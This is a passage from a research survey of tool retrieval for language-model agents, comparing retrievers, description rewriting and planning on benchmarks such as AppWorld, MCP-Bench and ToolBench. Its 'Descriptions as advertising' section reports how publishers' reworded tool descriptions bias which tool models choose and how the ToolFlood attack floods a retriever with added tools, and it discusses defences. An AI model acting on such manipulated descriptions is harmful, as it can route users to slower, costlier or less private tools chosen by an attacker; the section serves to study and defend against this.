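Completeness drops from 58–67% on requests with one gold tool to 8–17% on those with four or more. This drop is hard to see in the overall score because 55% of the requests have only one gold tool. For example, bge-base scores 50.7% overall, but 67.2% on requests with one gold tool and 30.3% on the rest.

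Completeness drops slightly less than it would if misses were independent. On requests with two gold tools, bge-base has a recall of 61%, so independent misses would give a completeness of 37%, but the observed figure is 43%. For three tools, independent misses would give 10%, but the observed figure is 17%. Misses therefore cluster in the harder requests, as in the earlier calculations, but completeness still falls steeply.

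The best retriever also changes with the number of tools. On requests that need one tool, bge-base beats COLT's first stage by two to four points (95% confidence interval). On requests that need two, COLT's first stage leads by 8 to 12 points. Decomposition is the only method that clearly beats bge-base on requests that need four or more tools. COLT was trained on ToolBench data, but it still led bge-base by 34.7% to 31.7% on requests that need several tools after Zhang removed the three ToolBench pools. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by researchers at Apple, found a similar reversal when a language model planned the task before the search.

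Some of the drop may occur because the gold sets omit equivalent tools. A retriever loses credit when it returns a valid substitute for a labelled tool, and this can happen up to four times on a request with four labelled tools.

### The AppWorld and MCP-Bench test pools

For the main comparison, Zhang used two smaller pools in which tools often depend on one another. One, AppWorld, simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Amazon, with 457 APIs and about 100 fictitious users. An agent can send email or spend money there without real consequences, and a program checks whether the agent completed the task.

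AppWorld doesn't list the APIs needed for its test tasks. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a series of calls for each of the 585 tasks, ran the calls in the simulator, and kept the 345 series that gave the correct result. Human annotators then checked those. Two experienced software developers had labelled which outputs of each API could serve as inputs to another. Zhang counted an API as required if the solution called it or if it produced an input for one of those calls. The resulting sets of required APIs range from 2 to 12, with a median of 6. They exclude the APIs that hold the user's passwords, which AppWorld agents always receive, but include each app's login API.

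This selection probably makes the test easier. *ProST* (2025) lists 168 "normal" tasks and 417 "challenge" tasks in the two official test sets. The challenge tasks involve apps and APIs absent from the training tasks. The 345 requests include 77% of the normal tasks but only 52% of the challenge tasks, because GPT-4.1 failed on more of the challenge tasks.

The second pool comes from *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which connected agents to 28 working MCP servers for finance, travel, medicine and other fields. A language model looked for chains of tools in which one tool's output could feed the next, wrote a task for each chain, and then rewrote the task without naming any tools or steps. One task is to plan a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver, with driving times, weather, campsites and park alerts.

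Zhang used 103 of these tasks and a pool of 257 tools. The gold sets contain the tools named in the language model's original plans, so other combinations might also work. The median set has 6 tools for tasks on one server, 10 for two servers and 11 for three. The largest set has 20 tools, so a shortlist of 16 could not include them all.

### How the methods look for several tools

BM25, bge-base and e5-base compare the whole request with each tool definition. The other methods are designed to find tools that this comparison would miss.

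Zhang's version of decomposition prompts a language model once to split the request into short parts, including implicit steps such as looking up an item before acting on it. The program then searches for tools for each part separately and merges the results by taking the first tool for each part, then the second for each, and so on. With four parts and no duplicates, a shortlist of 16 has room for four tools per part.

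AnyTool uses language-model agents that browse a hierarchy of apps and APIs, while MCP-Zero has a language model describe the server and operation it needs before searching for them.

#### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph links each tool to the tools that use its output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Skills*, first find a few tools that match the request, then spread their scores along the links. They repeat this calculation until the scores settle:

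```
score(tool) = α × match with the request + (1 − α) × score passed on by linked tools
```

Suppose a request scores 1 against the tool for following an artist and 0 against the login tool, and the two tools are linked only to each other. If α is 0.5 and scores can pass in both directions, the scores settle at 0.67 for the follow tool and 0.33 for the login tool. The login tool can then make the shortlist even though the request never mentions logging in.

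The direction matters because each link in the graph runs from the tool that produces an output to the tool that uses it. If scores could pass only in that direction, the login tool's score would stay at 0. Liu and colleagues tested this on a library of 200 skills with a shortlist of eight. Completeness was 42.1% when scores could pass both ways, 31.1% when they could pass only forwards, and 36.8% without the graph.

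Before any request arrives, *Tool Graph Retriever* mixes each tool's vector with those of the tools linked to it. This raised the completeness@10 of the ToolBench retriever from 62.4% to 78.8% on API-Bank, a pool of 119 tools, and from 69% to 73% on ToolBench's G1 requests.

The gains can be much larger when the links between tools are known. In *Graph RAG-Tool Fusion*, Lumer, Basavaraju and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 573 fictional tools with an average of 6.3 dependencies each. Their retriever followed the benchmark's own dependency graph and scored 0.86 on average precision, a ranking measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary embedding search. Most real tool pools have no such graph, and language models don't reliably build one from documentation. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify possible AppWorld links as strong, weak or absent, it was right 47.7%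 of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

#### Set-level retrieval

Set-level methods take account of which tools work together, so that several tools for one need don't crowd out the tools for another. COLT builds this knowledge into each tool's vector but still ranks the tools one at a time, as Hong, Dong and colleagues point out in *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026). Their own method, HYSET, scores whole sets:

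```
score(set) = match between the set and the request + sum over pairs of how well the two tools combine
```

The pair scores depend on the size of the set. In ToolBench, a currency converter and a weather tool occur together in 0.4% of two-tool sets but 23% of four-tool sets. HYSET can't score every set in a pool of thousands of tools, so it first picks 20 tools and then scores all 21,699 sets of one to five of them. On ToolBench, HYSET's completeness@5 was 77.6% and COLT's was 69.0%.

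### Completeness and cost

Zhang trained COLT and a simplified HYSET on labelled requests from each pool and used the other methods without training. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the language model throughout. In the table, figures separated by a slash are for AppWorld and MCP-Bench. The calls and waiting times are medians per request.

| Method | Completeness@16, AppWorld | Completeness@16, MCP-Bench | Language-model calls | Waiting time for those calls | Needed in advance |
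|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 12.6% | 0 | none | Nothing |
| bge-base | 2.0% | 27.2% | 0 | none | Nothing |
| e5-base | 6.4% | 33.0% | 0 | none | Nothing |
| Decomposition | 3.5% | 35.9% | 1 | 6 / 16 seconds | Nothing |
| MCP-Zero | 0% | 24.3% | 1 | 4 / 12 seconds | Nothing |
| Graph-of-Skills | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0 | none | A dependency graph |
| AnyTool | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31 / 38 | 307 / 311 seconds | Tools grouped by app or server |
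| COLT | 32.8% | 58.3% | 0 | none | 90 / 75 labelled requests |
| HYSET, simplified | 0% | 3.9% | 0 | none | 90 / 75 labelled requests |

COLT and AnyTool are roughly equal on AppWorld, where the confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 points in COLT's favour to 3 in AnyTool's. COLT leads every other method on MCP-Bench. COLT makes no language-model calls, but someone has to write and label its training requests. On AppWorld, Zhang also used 57 more labelled requests to choose the best version of the model.

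AnyTool's search uses about 100,000 tokens per AppWorld request, more than the roughly 65,000 needed to send the definitions of all the AppWorld APIs once. However, an agent that sent all the definitions with each of 19 model calls would use 1.2 million tokens, most of them at the cheaper cached rate. On MCP-Bench, AnyTool completed only four more of the 103 sets than decomposition did with a single call.

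Zhang concludes that no untrained method with at most one language-model call per request completes more than 10% of the AppWorld sets, but one variant in the same paper, Graph-of-Skills, reached 11.9% when a program built the graph only from declared inputs and outputs. Adding links from a language model lowered that figure and reduced recall@16 from 47% to 37%. On MCP-Bench, the language model's links helped slightly, because none of the tools there declares its outputs and the program could not create any links by itself.

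Some methods look much better on recall than on completeness. Decomposition raised bge-base's recall@16 on AppWorld from 19% to 42%, but raised completeness only from 2.0% to 3.5%.

COLT's advantage also depends on how familiar the apps are. It completed 58.9% of the sets for AppWorld's normal tasks but only 17.1% for the challenge tasks. AnyTool, which had no training, fell from 42.6% to 22.7%. The challenge tasks are evidently harder for both, but COLT's larger drop suggests its training helps less with unfamiliar apps.

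On MCP-Bench, COLT's test tasks used the same 28 servers as its training tasks. COLT may have learned mainly which tools belong to the same server, which is useful for single-server tasks because they typically need six tools. Its completeness was 78% for tasks on one server, 47% for two and 17% for three. AnyTool completed five of the 18 three-server tasks, COLT completed three, and the other methods completed none.

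HYSET's scores are weak evidence of how well the full method works. Zhang left out the part of training that rewards sets of APIs with which an agent completes the task, because the code for running the agent is not public. Hong and colleagues found that this part adds less than a point of completeness on ToolBench, so a shortage of data is a more likely cause of the collapse. Hong and colleagues trained on about 200,000 requests, while Zhang had at most 90. HYSET also learns a separate matrix of pair weights for each set size. At the default settings, each matrix has about 590,000 numbers, and Zhang's version needed 12 matrices to cover sets of up to 13 APIs.

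### Why the sets were incomplete

Zhang sorted the incomplete AppWorld requests by what was missing from the first 16 results. A target is an API whose output no other required API uses, such as the one that follows an artist. A prerequisite supplies an input to another required API, as the login API does. A request counts as a target failure if any target is missing. The next column counts requests where every target was present but a prerequisite of one of the retrieved APIs was missing.

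| Method | Incomplete requests | Missing a target | Missing only prerequisites | Missing APIs ranked 17th to 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 232 | 163 | 69 | 58% |
| AnyTool | 241 | 79 | 162 | 11% |
| Graph-of-Skills | 312 | 250 | 62 | 8% |
| e5-base | 323 | 283 | 40 | 33% |
| Decomposition | 333 | 190 | 143 | 30% |
| BM25 | 345 | 282 | 63 | 21% |

COLT ranked most of the APIs it missed between 17th and 50th, including 90% of those it missed on MCP-Bench. Zhang suggests that a longer shortlist or a reranker could recover them. However, COLT missed an average of three APIs per incomplete request, and a request becomes complete only if all of them are recovered. A shortlist of 50 would also include nearly a fifth of the MCP-Bench pool, which would remove much of the benefit of retrieval.

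AnyTool usually found the API that the request described and then stopped. Three quarters of its lists had fewer than 16 APIs, so there was room for the prerequisites. Decomposition also missed many prerequisites, even though its prompt included an instruction to cover implicit steps.

A dependency graph could be more useful at this point than in the first search. Lee and colleagues tested a retriever after specifying the target API and which of its inputs was missing. Text similarity ranked the right API to supply that input among the first five results 58.6% of the time. Moving linked APIs to the top raised this to 88.7% with the developers' graph, and to 78.3% with a graph from a language model fine-tuned on a different set of APIs. Ranking still matters because an AppWorld API has an average of 32 possible suppliers, too many to add them all to the shortlist.

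Another option is to search again as the task proceeds. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (2025) bases each search on the request and the tools already called, so the retriever doesn't have to predict every step at the start.

BM25, the embedding models and Graph-of-Skills usually missed at least one target. Graph-of-Skills can't make up for this by following links, because the links help only after it has found a relevant tool.

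Zhang also checked whether the structure of the dependencies between APIs affects the results. In 258 AppWorld requests, all the required APIs are linked. The other 87 requests combine two or more separate groups. AnyTool completed 38% of the linked sets and 8% of the sets with separate groups, and COLT completed 37% and 20%. But the requests with separate groups need more APIs, a median of seven compared with four. Among sets of equal size, AnyTool showed no clear difference, and COLT did 13 points better on those with separate groups. COLT's advantage there depends heavily on requests that need six APIs, where it completed 12 of 30 sets with separate groups and none of the 30 linked sets.

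The number of APIs needed per request had a much clearer effect. For the 81 requests that need eight or more, COLT completed no sets and AnyTool completed three.

### Whether complete sets lead to finished tasks

To see whether completeness matters in practice, Zhang ran AppWorld's official agent on 60 randomly chosen test tasks. The agent attempted each task once with only the gold APIs and once with only COLT's first 16 results. It could not search for more APIs.

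| Tasks | Solved with COLT's shortlist | Solved with the gold set |
|---|---|---|
| 21 tasks where the shortlist was complete | 21 | 20 |
| 39 tasks where the shortlist was incomplete | 2 | 26 |
| All 60 tasks | 23 | 46 |

Missing APIs account for most of the failures on tasks where COLT's shortlist was incomplete. With the gold set, the agent solved two thirds of these tasks, though they were somewhat harder than the tasks with complete shortlists. The agent used about twice as many prompt tokens with COLT's shortlists as with the gold set, and its median number of steps rose from 19 to 32.

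Missing tools are probably less harmful in pools with many substitutes. In AppWorld, the labels list alternative suppliers for only 48 of 3,801 inputs, so an agent seldom has another way to get an ID or a token. In Qin and colleagues' tests on ToolBench, by contrast, the agent did as well with retrieved APIs as with the labelled ones. In *LiveMCPBench*, Mo (2025) studied 95 everyday tasks with 527 MCP tools and attributed nearly half of all failures to retrieval errors, a smaller share than in AppWorld.

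### Limits of the comparison

The comparison can't show how much of COLT's lead comes from its set-level design. COLT was trained on requests from each test pool, while the embedding models it beat were not. In Qu and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning on text produced most of COLT's gains, so bge-base might also have improved substantially with the same 75 to 90 requests. HYSET, the other set-level method, was also trained on those requests and scored close to zero.

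The embedding models are also small. Newer and larger ones do better on ToolRet, and they would probably score higher than bge-base here and improve decomposition, MCP-Zero and Graph-of-Skills, which all used it. The 10% ceiling on AppWorld therefore applies to these methods with small embedding models.

All the language-model steps used DeepSeek-V3.2, and a stronger model might make AnyTool's results more complete or let it finish with fewer calls. Zhang cites a test of MCP gateways in which replacing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.1 lowered task success by 37.6 points when the agent had to browse a hierarchy, but by 11.9 points when it received every tool at once.

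MCP-Zero had further handicaps. It normally requests tools one at a time during a task, but Zhang had it make all its requests at the start. It then usually made only one request, and each request returned at most three tools, so most of its AppWorld lists were too short to be complete.

The AppWorld results also rest on fewer distinct situations than requests. According to *Position* (2026), the benchmark's 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios, with an average of three versions of each. Zhang's confidence intervals treat every request as independent, so they are probably too narrow. For example, the 12 six-API sets that COLT completed may come from as few as four scenarios.

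## Experiments that rewrite tool descriptions or requests

A developer can also improve retrieval without changing the retriever, by rewriting the tool definitions or the requests it compares. A program can rewrite the definitions once, before any request arrives, but rewriting requests takes a language-model call for each one. Both approaches raised scores substantially in some experiments and lowered them in others. This sensitivity to wording also lets a tool's publisher influence which tools agents find and use.

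### Adding fields to tool definitions

Many tool definitions give a retriever little useful information. *Tools are under-documented*, the paper that introduced the Tool-Embed retriever, used a language model to judge 300 definitions sampled from ToolRet. About 42% lacked either a clear account of the tool's function or enough guidance on when to use it.

The researchers then expanded the definitions in ToolRet's whole pool to create a new benchmark, Tool-DE. (It appears as Tool-REX in one ICLR 2026 conference record of *Tools are under-documented*.) The language model Qwen3-32B read each definition and wrote up to five new fields: a description of the function, tags, when to use the tool, its limitations, and example usage. It always wrote the first two but added the others only if the definition supported them. A second model checked the new fields for unsupported content, and GPT-4o rewrote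 the roughly 600 sets of fields that failed. People inspected 100 of the rewritten sets and found no errors, but did not inspect the 98.5% of sets that had passed the automatic check.

The final version leaves out example usage and lengthens the average definition from 132 to 178 tokens. The table shows how this affected retrievers not trained on tools.

| Retriever | NDCG@10, original | NDCG@10, expanded | Completeness@10, original | Completeness@10, expanded |
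|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 39.0% | 40.1% |
| GritLM-7B | 41.1 | 43.5 | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 42.7 | 43.2 | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| e5-mistral-7b | 40.0 | 38.9 | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 43.1 | 43.3 | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 45.5 | 45.7 | 47.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 46.2 | 46.2 | 47.5% | 46.7% |

Only BM25 and GritLM gained more than a point of NDCG, and the two strongest retrievers found slightly fewer complete sets. The new fields mostly restate the definition. That gives BM25 more words to match, but a good embedding model can often recognise the same meaning without them.

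Judging by the scores, these requests probably included ToolRet's instructions, as the requests in Zhu and colleagues' test did. The effect could differ for requests without instructions.

Expansion helped more when the retriever was also trained on expanded definitions. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Embedding-4B on the original definitions raised its NDCG@10 from 45.5 to 49.2, while training and testing it on expanded definitions raised it to 52.2. Fine-tuning accounts for slightly more than half of the gain, and expansion for the rest.

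The researchers added each field to the original definitions by itself, then removed each one from the fully expanded version, and measured the effect on BM25 and GritLM. The function description and the advice on when to use a tool helped most. Example usage helped least and often lowered GritLM's score, so the final version omits it.

### Adding example requests

Example requests worked much better in an experiment at Google. In *Re-Invoke*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2024) had a language model read each tool definition and write ten requests the tool could serve. They appended each request to a separate copy of the definition, converted all ten copies into vectors, and used the average as the tool's vector. The retriever needed no training.

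Re-Invoke also rewrites the user's request. A language model removes background information and lists the separate things the user wants, and the retriever searches for each one. In one of the paper's examples, a user is planning a trip to France and wants to improve their French. Searching with the whole request finds a travel assistant, although the user needs a language-learning tool.

The table shows NDCG@5 with a Google embedding model. ToolE is a dataset whose tool definitions contain only a name and a description.

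| Requests | Original texts | Example requests added | User's intents extracted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G1 | 59.6 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| ToolBench G2 | 38.8 | 41.4 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| ToolBench G3 | 46.3 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| ToolE, one tool | 65.2 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 78.2 |
| ToolE, several tools | 53.0 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 72.3 |

Example requests helped most on ToolE, where the definitions are short. Extracting intents helped most on ToolBench's G2 and G3 requests, which combine several products. It did nothing for G1 requests, where the separate searches kept finding the same APIs.

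The number of invented requests per tool may explain part of the conflict with Tool-DE. With one request per tool, Re-Invoke scored no better than the original definitions on G1 and about a point worse on G2 and G3. With five it scored better on all three, and with ten slightly better again. Dropping the definition and keeping only the invented requests lowered the G1 score to 49.2, so the requests supplement the documentation but do not replace it.

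Nobody has to label the invented requests, and a new or substantially changed tool needs only ten of its own.

#### When only some tools have examples

Real requests from past use are another source of examples, but new tools have none. Chakraborty (2026), in *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval of Unused Tools*, measured how this affects retrieval on 3,180 ToolBench APIs. One group of tools had no past requests, while most of the others had some. The study added each past request to the index as an extra entry and scored each tool by its best-matching entry. The table shows the share of test requests for which a correct tool was among the first five results.

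| Text in the index | Tools without past requests | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| Plus each tool's past requests | 40.0% | 80.1% |
| Plus requests that belong to other tools | 42.4% | 51.0% |
| Plus documentation that belongs to other tools | 64.0% | 65.3% |
| Plus one request for every tool | 47.2% | 53.0% |
| Documentation and past requests scored separately | 78.5% | 80.6% |

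Adding past requests made previously used tools easier to find but pushed many unused ones off the shortlist. Requests copied from unrelated tools did almost as much damage, while copied documentation did much less. This may be because any text phrased as a request resembles a new request. The test requests also came from the same source as the past ones, so a shared writing style could have the same effect.

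In the fifth row, a language model invented a request for each tool that lacked a real one, which recovered only a small part of the loss. Re-Invoke avoids the imbalance by using invented requests for every tool.

The last row shows a better remedy. Chakraborty calculates one score from a tool's documentation and another from its best-matching past request, and puts both on a common scale. Tools with past requests get a weighted average of the two scores, and the others keep their documentation score. A used tool can still overtake an unused one, but it no longer has a separate chance to match for each past request. On a second pool, of 2,159 MCP tools, adding past requests to the index cut the success rate for unused tools from 48.6% to 20.3%, and separate scoring again avoided the loss.

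### Scoring each field separately

Separate scores also help with ordinary definitions. Multi-Field Tool Retrieval, by Tang, Su and colleagues, uses GPT-4o-mini to reorganise every definition into four fields: description, parameters, response and examples. For each request, the same model identifies the separate needs and writes matching text for each field. The program first gives it the 20 tool descriptions that BM25 ranks highest for the request, to help it use the pool's vocabulary.

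The retriever then compares description with description, response with response, and so on:

```
score(tool) = sum over fields of weight × similarity − penalty for missing parameters
```

If a request has several needs, each of the description, response and examples fields is scored by its highest similarity to any one need. A penalty is meant to lower the scores of tools that require an input the user has not supplied. Training on labelled requests sets the weights but leaves the embedding model unchanged.

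One test request came from a podcast producer who wanted to remove background noise from recordings. The correct tool's definition mixed its purpose, speech enhancement, with details of the model's architecture and training data. BM25 ranked the tool 24th with this definition and first with one that used separate fields.

The researchers tested parts of the method on their own. These are NDCG@10 scores for MiniLM, a small embedding model:

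| Text compared | ToolBench | APIGen | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original definition and request | 27.9 | 71.3 | 61.1 |
| Reorganised definition, original request | 29.4 | 64.8 | 57.7 |
| Original definition, rewritten request | 30.0 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Both rewritten, compared as whole texts | 28.8 | 59.0 | 66.2 |
| Both rewritten, fields scored separately with equal weights | 50.7 | 84.7 | 71.4 |
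| Full method | 54.1 | 85.2 | 72.4 |

Rewriting alone did not reliably improve retrieval. On APIGen, whose definitions were already good, rewriting both the tool descriptions and the requests lowered MiniLM's score by 12 points. Comparing the same rewritten texts field by field produced a gain of 13 points.

The description was the most useful single field, followed by examples. Parameters did poorly because their names and types reveal little about what a tool is for. The best weights depended on the data and the retriever. On Toolink, a set of functions written by a language model, the response field received 53% of the weight with one embedding model and 18% with another.

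On a pool of 20,476 tools from five datasets, the nine retrievers scored between 32.7 and 42.9 with the original texts and between 54.8 and 59.0 with the full method. BM25 reached 58.1, within a point of the best embedding model. The choice of retriever mattered much less once a language model had rewritten the request and the tool definitions in the same form.

These gains depend partly on labelled data, because the weights were trained on four fifths of each dataset's requests. Equal weights worked nearly as well for MiniLM. For E5-Base, another embedding model, equal weights gave no real improvement on ToolBench (47.3, against 47.2 with the original texts), while trained weights gave 55.2.

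Better retrieval also helped an agent complete more tasks. When Multi-Field Tool Retrieval chose its ten APIs, the agent completed 5.5 to 11.9 percentage points more of the test tasks, depending on the underlying retriever. Tang, Su and colleagues recommend giving the agent the original definitions rather than rewritten ones, which may contain invented details that would make the call fail.

### Searching with generated queries

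Rewriting a request can help when the user's wording would lead the search to the wrong tools. Kachuee, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Tool Retrieval by Leveraging Large Language Models for Query Generation*, give the example of a user who is bored after watching television all day and asks for something to do. Searching with the original request may return tools for finding TV programmes, although the user wants to get out of the house.

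Researchers at Amazon had a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model describe the tools each request needed, then searched using both those descriptions and the original request. They tested this on 1,831 ToolBench APIs and kept 373 of them out of the training data.

| Source of the search text | Recall@5, familiar APIs | Recall@5, unfamiliar APIs |
|---|---|---|
| User's request alone | 63.8% | 75.3% |
| LLaMA without further training | 57.9% | 71.8% |
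| LLaMA trained to write the correct APIs' descriptions | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| LLaMA trained on its own most successful queries | 85.3% | 78.5% |

Before the model was trained to describe tools, its descriptions made retrieval worse, and it sometimes answered the user instead. Training it to reproduce the correct descriptions worked very well for APIs seen in training but barely helped with new ones.

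The model in the last row was trained differently. It wrote several sets of queries for each request, a program ran the searches, and the model trained on the queries that ranked the correct APIs highest. After five rounds, this gave the best results on unfamiliar APIs. Further rounds kept improving retrieval of familiar APIs but eventually worsened retrieval of unfamiliar ones.

Stronger models can write useful descriptions without such training. In Sengupta and colleagues' ToolDreamer, GPT-4.1 generates one or more hypothetical tools that might help, writing its reasoning, a name and a description for each. The retriever searches separately for each one and merges the rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, which PayPal also uses to combine BM25 with embeddings.

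Keeping the user's request in the search text was important. The table gives the average NDCG@10 on ToolRet's requests, with each search limited to one of the three kinds of tool.

| Search text | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 29.6 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Imagined tools alone | 30.0 | 38.8 | 39.8 |
| Request and imagined tools | 33.8 | 41.3 | 42.5 |

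Sengupta and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of the Qwen3 model for each type of search text. To train on imagined tools, they used 5,000 requests and paired each imagined tool with the most similar gold tool. This training raised the score only about a point above the untrained retriever's with the same search text, so most of the benefit comes from the text. Letting GPT-4.1 choose and order the final ten tools, instead of merging the rankings by formula, raised the score by another four points, to 46.5.

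An earlier version of the idea failed in the Google experiment. Chen and colleagues had an older language model write one imaginary tool document per request and searched with that document instead of the request. NDCG@5 fell from 38.8 to 22.2 on G2 requests and by about 16 points on both G1 and G3. This version used a weaker model, lost the user's own words, and put all the user's needs into one document. Extracting the user's intents with the same language model raised the G2 score to 51.6. This method also splits the request, but without making the model guess how a tool's documentation is worded.

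ToolDreamer makes searches slower. In the researchers' example, an ordinary search took about 0.04 seconds. Generating the imagined tools added 2.5 seconds with GPT-4.1, or 8 seconds with Qwen3-32B on one data-centre GPU, and the extra searches and merging added another half a second.

### Retrieving first or planning first

Zhang, Surana and colleagues at Apple compared the two orders of retrieval and planning on 46,984 ToolBench APIs. In "retrieve-then-plan", the program searches with the request itself and gives the results to a language model, which plans the task. In "plan-then-retrieve", the language model first drafts a plan with imagined tools, each with a name and a reason for using it. The program searches for each imagined tool, ranks every API by its similarity to the closest one, and returns the top results for the final plan. Both methods used the same embedding model, GTE-base,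 and the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Requests | Recall@5, retrieve first | Recall@5, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| G1 (one product) | 37.2% | 28.9% |
| G2 (several products, one category) | 14.3% | 18.8% |
| G3 (several products, related by purpose) | 16.0% | 17.2% |

Retrieving first was better for requests about a single product, and planning first was better for G2 requests. The difference on G3 was too small to be reliable. In a repeat of the test with another language model, gpt-oss-120b, the first two results held, but retrieving first did slightly better on G3.

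All the scores are low partly because the gold sets contain every API that ToolBench's reference solution called. These sets averaged 5.2 APIs for G1 requests and 6.5 for G2, so a shortlist of five often could not include them all.

#### Lost names and separated needs

G1 requests often contain words from the correct API's name. One user asked for programming memes from Reddit, and the pool has an API called "Programming Memes Reddit". Gemini imagined a general `reddit_api_client`. Searching with that name missed the correct API, while searching with the request found it. Similarly, a request for the latest news about crime in Germany became `news_article_search_api`, which led the search away from "German Police and Crime News Live".

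Invented tool names help when a request combines several needs. One user planning a surprise marriage proposal wanted romantic lines and media from Instagram. Gemini generated names for two tools, one for generating text and one for downloading from Instagram. Searching with the two names found both correct APIs, while searching with the whole request found only one. Splitting the request avoids the midpoint problem described earlier and, unlike the split in Zhu and colleagues' recheck, did not use the answers.

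The separate searches succeed even though the closest API was correct for only 41% of imagined tools on G1 and 25% on G3. Similarity scores don't help identify the incorrect matches, since on G1 they averaged 0.874 for correct matches and 0.872 for incorrect ones.

Part of plan-then-retrieve's advantage on G2 may come from searching more widely. It averages 2.4 imagined tools per request, so it chooses its five from up to about 12 candidates. Retrieve-then-plan with a shortlist of ten had 18.6% recall on G2, about the same as plan-then-retrieve with five. A developer using retrieve-then-plan could therefore get about the same recall by passing five more definitions to the agent.

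#### From 1,000 to 47,000 APIs

The researchers repeated the comparison on smaller pools, which contained all the gold APIs for the requests plus a random selection of others. The table gives recall@5.

| APIs in the pool | G1, retrieve first | G1, plan first | G2, retrieve first | G2, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| 5,000 | 53.6% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 29.4% |
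| 10,000 | 48.4% | 41.4% | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| 20,000 | 43.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 22.6% |
| 46,984 | 37.5% | 29.7% | 14.3% | 18.5% |

Retrieval got steadily worse as the pool grew, but the better method for each type of request stayed the same. Even in the smallest G2 pool, where every API is correct for at least one test request, recall was only 34% to 37%, so large numbers of irrelevant APIs are not the only cause of low scores on these requests.

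#### The cost of planning first

Drafting a plan raised token use by 75% to 104%, from roughly 220–240 tokens per request to 400–450. It also adds a full model call that has to finish before the search can begin, so users would wait longer. On G1 requests, they would also get worse results.

A system could use fewer tokens by planning first only when a request needs several products. In the ToolBench test, choosing the better method for each group of requests would use about 16% fewer tokens than always planning first. That calculation assumes the system knows which group a request belongs to. Zhang, Surana and colleagues suggest choosing the method based on the similarity score of the first search's top result, because a high score may mean that the user has named the API, but they leave testing this to future work.

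### Descriptions as advertising

So far, the people rewriting descriptions wanted users to find the right tool. In an open marketplace, each publisher writes its own descriptions and benefits when agents choose its tools. MCP does not require descriptions to be neutral or even accurate.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much wording alone affects which tool a model chooses. They edited the description of one tool in a pair that did the same thing, then gave models both tools. With the most effective edits, GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. Edits also shifted choices in a wider test of ten models, though by different amounts.

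The order of the tools also matters. When both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. Faghih and colleagues therefore tested every pair in both orders, so position does not explain the effect of wording.

In these tests, the model's success rate stayed about the same whichever tool it chose, because both tools worked equally well. In a real marketplace, the promoted tool could be slower, more expensive or worse at protecting the user's data. Honest documentation can also change which tool a model chooses. GPT-4.1 used a tool with usage examples, which MCP's guidance recommends, 1.13 times as often as the same tool without them, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 1.6 times as often.

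Blankenstein and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and a large Qwen3 model mostly favoured and avoided the same APIs within groups of interchangeable ones. A description that leads one model to choose an API may therefore have the same effect on several others, so switching models is a weak defence. Rewording the agent's instructions changed which APIs the models favoured but did not remove the bias.

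Manipulated descriptions can also affect retrieval, before the model makes any choice. *ToolFlood* (2026) reports an attack on embedding retrievers in which a small number of added tools push all the legitimate ones off the shortlist. On ToolBench, the attack succeeded up to 95% of the time when the added tools equaled 1% of the pool. When it succeeds, choosing more carefully would not help the model, because every candidate it receives comes from the attacker.

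A defence against this kind of attack has to control which tools enter the pool or how the retriever ranks them. An agent that searches a company catalogue in which every tool has been approved is less exposed than one that searches a public registry. Rewriting all definitions in a standard format might remove some promotional language, but it cannot show whether a description is true. Tool-DE's automatic check, for example, compares the new fields with the publisher's original text, so a false claim in that text would pass.

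## What extra and wrong candidates cost the agent

A shortlist can fail in three ways. For the login-bug request, it might leave out `slack_list_channels`, so the agent cannot post the message. It might contain all three needed tools plus several others, and the agent might pick the wrong ones. Or it might contain only tools that look suitable but aren't, such as a GitLab issue search for a company that uses GitHub. Then the best the agent can do is say that it lacks the right tool.

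The harm from a wrong call depends on the tool. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a test pool of 100 invented tools with several kinds of distractor. Some fit the topic but do the wrong job, such as `create_event` when the user wants to change an existing event. Others are right for a later step, such as `update_event` before the agent knows the event's ID. The pool also includes near-duplicates, tools from unrelated fields, and risky tools such as `delete_file` and `send_email`. Most experiments count both a mistaken search and a mistaken deletion as wrong answers, although the search wastes one call and the deletion may be permanent.

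### The same problems with and without the right tools

*ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned steps from worked solutions to mathematics problems into 12,369 small Python tools. It gave models each problem with only its gold tools, with the gold tools and five distractors, or with five distractors alone. The distractors came from the same branch of mathematics. The table shows the share of problems solved and how often the model called any tool.

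| Model | Gold tools only | Gold tools and distractors | Distractors only | Problems with a tool call (gold only / distractors only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 4% / 0.3% |
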